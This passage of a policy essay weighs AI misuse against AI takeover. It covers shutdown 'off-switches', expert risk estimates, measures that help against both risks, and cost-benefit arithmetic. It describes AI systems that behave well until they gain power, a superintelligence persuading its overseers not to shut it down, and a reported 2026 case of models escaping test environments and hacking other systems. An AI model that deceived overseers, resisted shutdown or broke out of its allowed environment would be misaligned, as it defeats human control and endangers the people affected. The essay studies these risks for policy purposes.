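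MIRI (2024) describes an "off-switch" that could lead to such a ban. Governments would identify the relevant companies, track their hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how to carry it out. Hinton dismisses kill switches because an AI much better than people at persuasion could talk the person in charge out of using one. His objection applies to a superintelligence that is already running, whereas MIRI wants to halt development before one exists. MIRI accepts that the off-switch is useless unless governments use it in time.

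The chance to learn depends on how quickly AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, argued that three years of work with near-human systems would make takeover look about three times less likely. There have already been some warnings to learn from. Egypt Independent reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a fix for today's systems may fail on a much more capable one, and no experiment on today's systems can show whether it will.

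Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger of catastrophic misalignment. They call it "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They argue mainly that companies test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

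That is a good argument against careless, over-literal machines, but it's weaker against a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by using AI tools and examining models' internals. The escapes of 2026 count somewhat against their confidence, because models with serious faults reached real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's case also has gaps, which Kraus (2025) describes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book.

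The dispute itself makes takeover harder to reduce. Governments can agree to act against fraud without first settling whether fraud exists.

### Remedies that conflict and remedies that help with both

Takeover is easier to prevent when there are few powerful AI systems, in few hands, and governments can watch them. But spreading AI widely can help resist misuse, because it gives hospitals, software makers and election officials tools as good as the attackers'. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see an inescapable tension between the two aims. They think open models, for example, strengthen competition and defence, but accept that such models could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

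In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present a halt to dangerous AI development as a remedy for misuse as well as takeover. A halt would prevent new kinds of attack that depend on more capable models. However, the agreement would keep today's AI available, which is already good enough for voice cloning, phishing and fake nude images.

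In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that catastrophic misuse is a serious worry but thinks strict limits on access would be ineffective and "freedom-damaging". Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments would have to control open models, and perhaps approve every release, to maintain such limits. They point to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who released such software. The government later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the attempt had succeeded, fraud would probably be worse today.

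| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Securing software, power grids and hospitals | Fewer attacks succeed | An AI system has fewer weaknesses to exploit |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Earlier warning of new methods | Earlier warning of uncontrolled behaviour |
| Filters on closed models | Stops some users, but not those with open models | Little |
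| Alignment research | Little, if the user intends harm | The main technical defence |
| Releasing strong models openly | Helps defenders and attackers | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model |
| Confining advanced AI to a few monitored sites | Slows the spread of new abilities, including to defenders | Makes a shutdown possible |

Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be "no regret" policies, and the top two rows are examples. The measure in the top row has limits, since a system much more capable than its defenders might find weaknesses they had missed. But it would make takeover harder, and it is worth doing to prevent ordinary crime even if takeover was never possible.

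These measures cost little compared with a worldwide halt, yet governments neglect them. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to act. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to update their systems, whereas a president can issue an order to one AI company with only a signature. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also worries that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. A risk can remain hard to reduce even when its remedy is well understood, because nobody organises the work.

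### What experts expected countermeasures to achieve

The Delphi study of 272 experts is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Besides its main scenario, with no new measures against AI risks, it included one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for the chance of catastrophe by 2030 in each:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Proportional fall |
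|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts' risk estimates fell by nine percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by eight for misalignment. The estimate for misalignment fell slightly more in proportion, but rounding alone could explain that difference. As a group, the experts did not expect either risk to be much easier to reduce than the other.

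Saeri and colleagues say their study leaves tractability "untouched". They did not specify the measures to the experts, because they worried that a concrete figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. So one expert might have imagined a few safety standards and another an international treaty. They also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

The percentages don't include costs, so they cannot show where money would do the most good. Suppose the measures against weapons and cyberattacks cost $100 billion and those against misalignment cost $10 billion. Each billion would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points if spent on weapons and cyberattacks, and by 0.8 if spent on misalignment. If the costs were the other way round, misuse would look much more tractable.

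Larger risks can also fall by more percentage points. If every expert cut each estimate by 45%, a 20% risk would drop by nine points and a 10% risk by four and a half, even if both were equally easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues add that work on some of the larger risks may already be under way. They cannot tell from their study design whether these explanations account for the results or whether the experts believed the larger risks were more tractable, and they suggest another Delphi study to assess the measures.

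The categories also fit the question badly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" leaves out most fraud and all sexual images, from which defenders can learn the most because the harm is repeated, and "misalignment" covers far more than takeover.

### What a billion dollars might buy

In an invented example, fraud costs $60 billion a year and a $1 billion programme would reduce it by 5%. The programme would save $3 billion in a year, three times its cost.

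Now suppose the government spends the $1 billion on preventing a takeover that would kill all 8 billion people, and values each life at $1 million. The benefit is the reduction in probability, Δp, multiplied by the number of lives and the value of each:

Δp × 8 billion × $1 million

If the takeover programme cuts the probability of takeover by 1 in 10,000, it is worth $800 billion, far more than the fraud programme. If it cuts the probability by 1 in 10 million, it is worth $0.8 billion, less than it costs. The two programmes are worth the same if the reduction is about 1 in 2.7 million.

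Nobody can measure a change that small. A percentage point is about 27,000 times as large, and experts' estimates of AI catastrophe differ by several points. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such probabilities have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but there are no past takeovers to count and no precise model of one. Their criticism applies even more strongly to estimates of how much one programme changes the probability, though it does not show that the effect is small.

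The fraud figure is firmer because a government can run the programme in one region and compare losses there with losses in another. But it still depends on which losses count as AI misuse. A 5% cut in the $20.9 billion of losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 would save about $1 billion, roughly what the programme costs. If the programme affected only the $893 million that victims linked to AI, the same cut would save about $45 million.

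Estimates for biological weapons, like those for takeover, rest on experts' guesses about an event with no precedent. The median estimates in the 2025 study of biological risk implied that, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, safeguards and DNA screening would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 1.25% to 0.4%. At $1 million per life, that reduction is worth $0.85 billion a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, and $85 billion if it kills 10 million.

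A measure that reduces both risks can be worth funding even when neither benefit would justify it alone. If $1 billion spent on securing hospitals and power grids prevented $0.5 billion of ordinary damage and cut the chance of takeover by 1 in 10 million, a reduction valued at $0.8 billion, the total benefit would be $1.3 billion. A government that doubted the takeover figure would need to find only another $0.5 billion of ordinary damage prevented by the same work to justify the spending, and it could check that amount against hospital and power company records.
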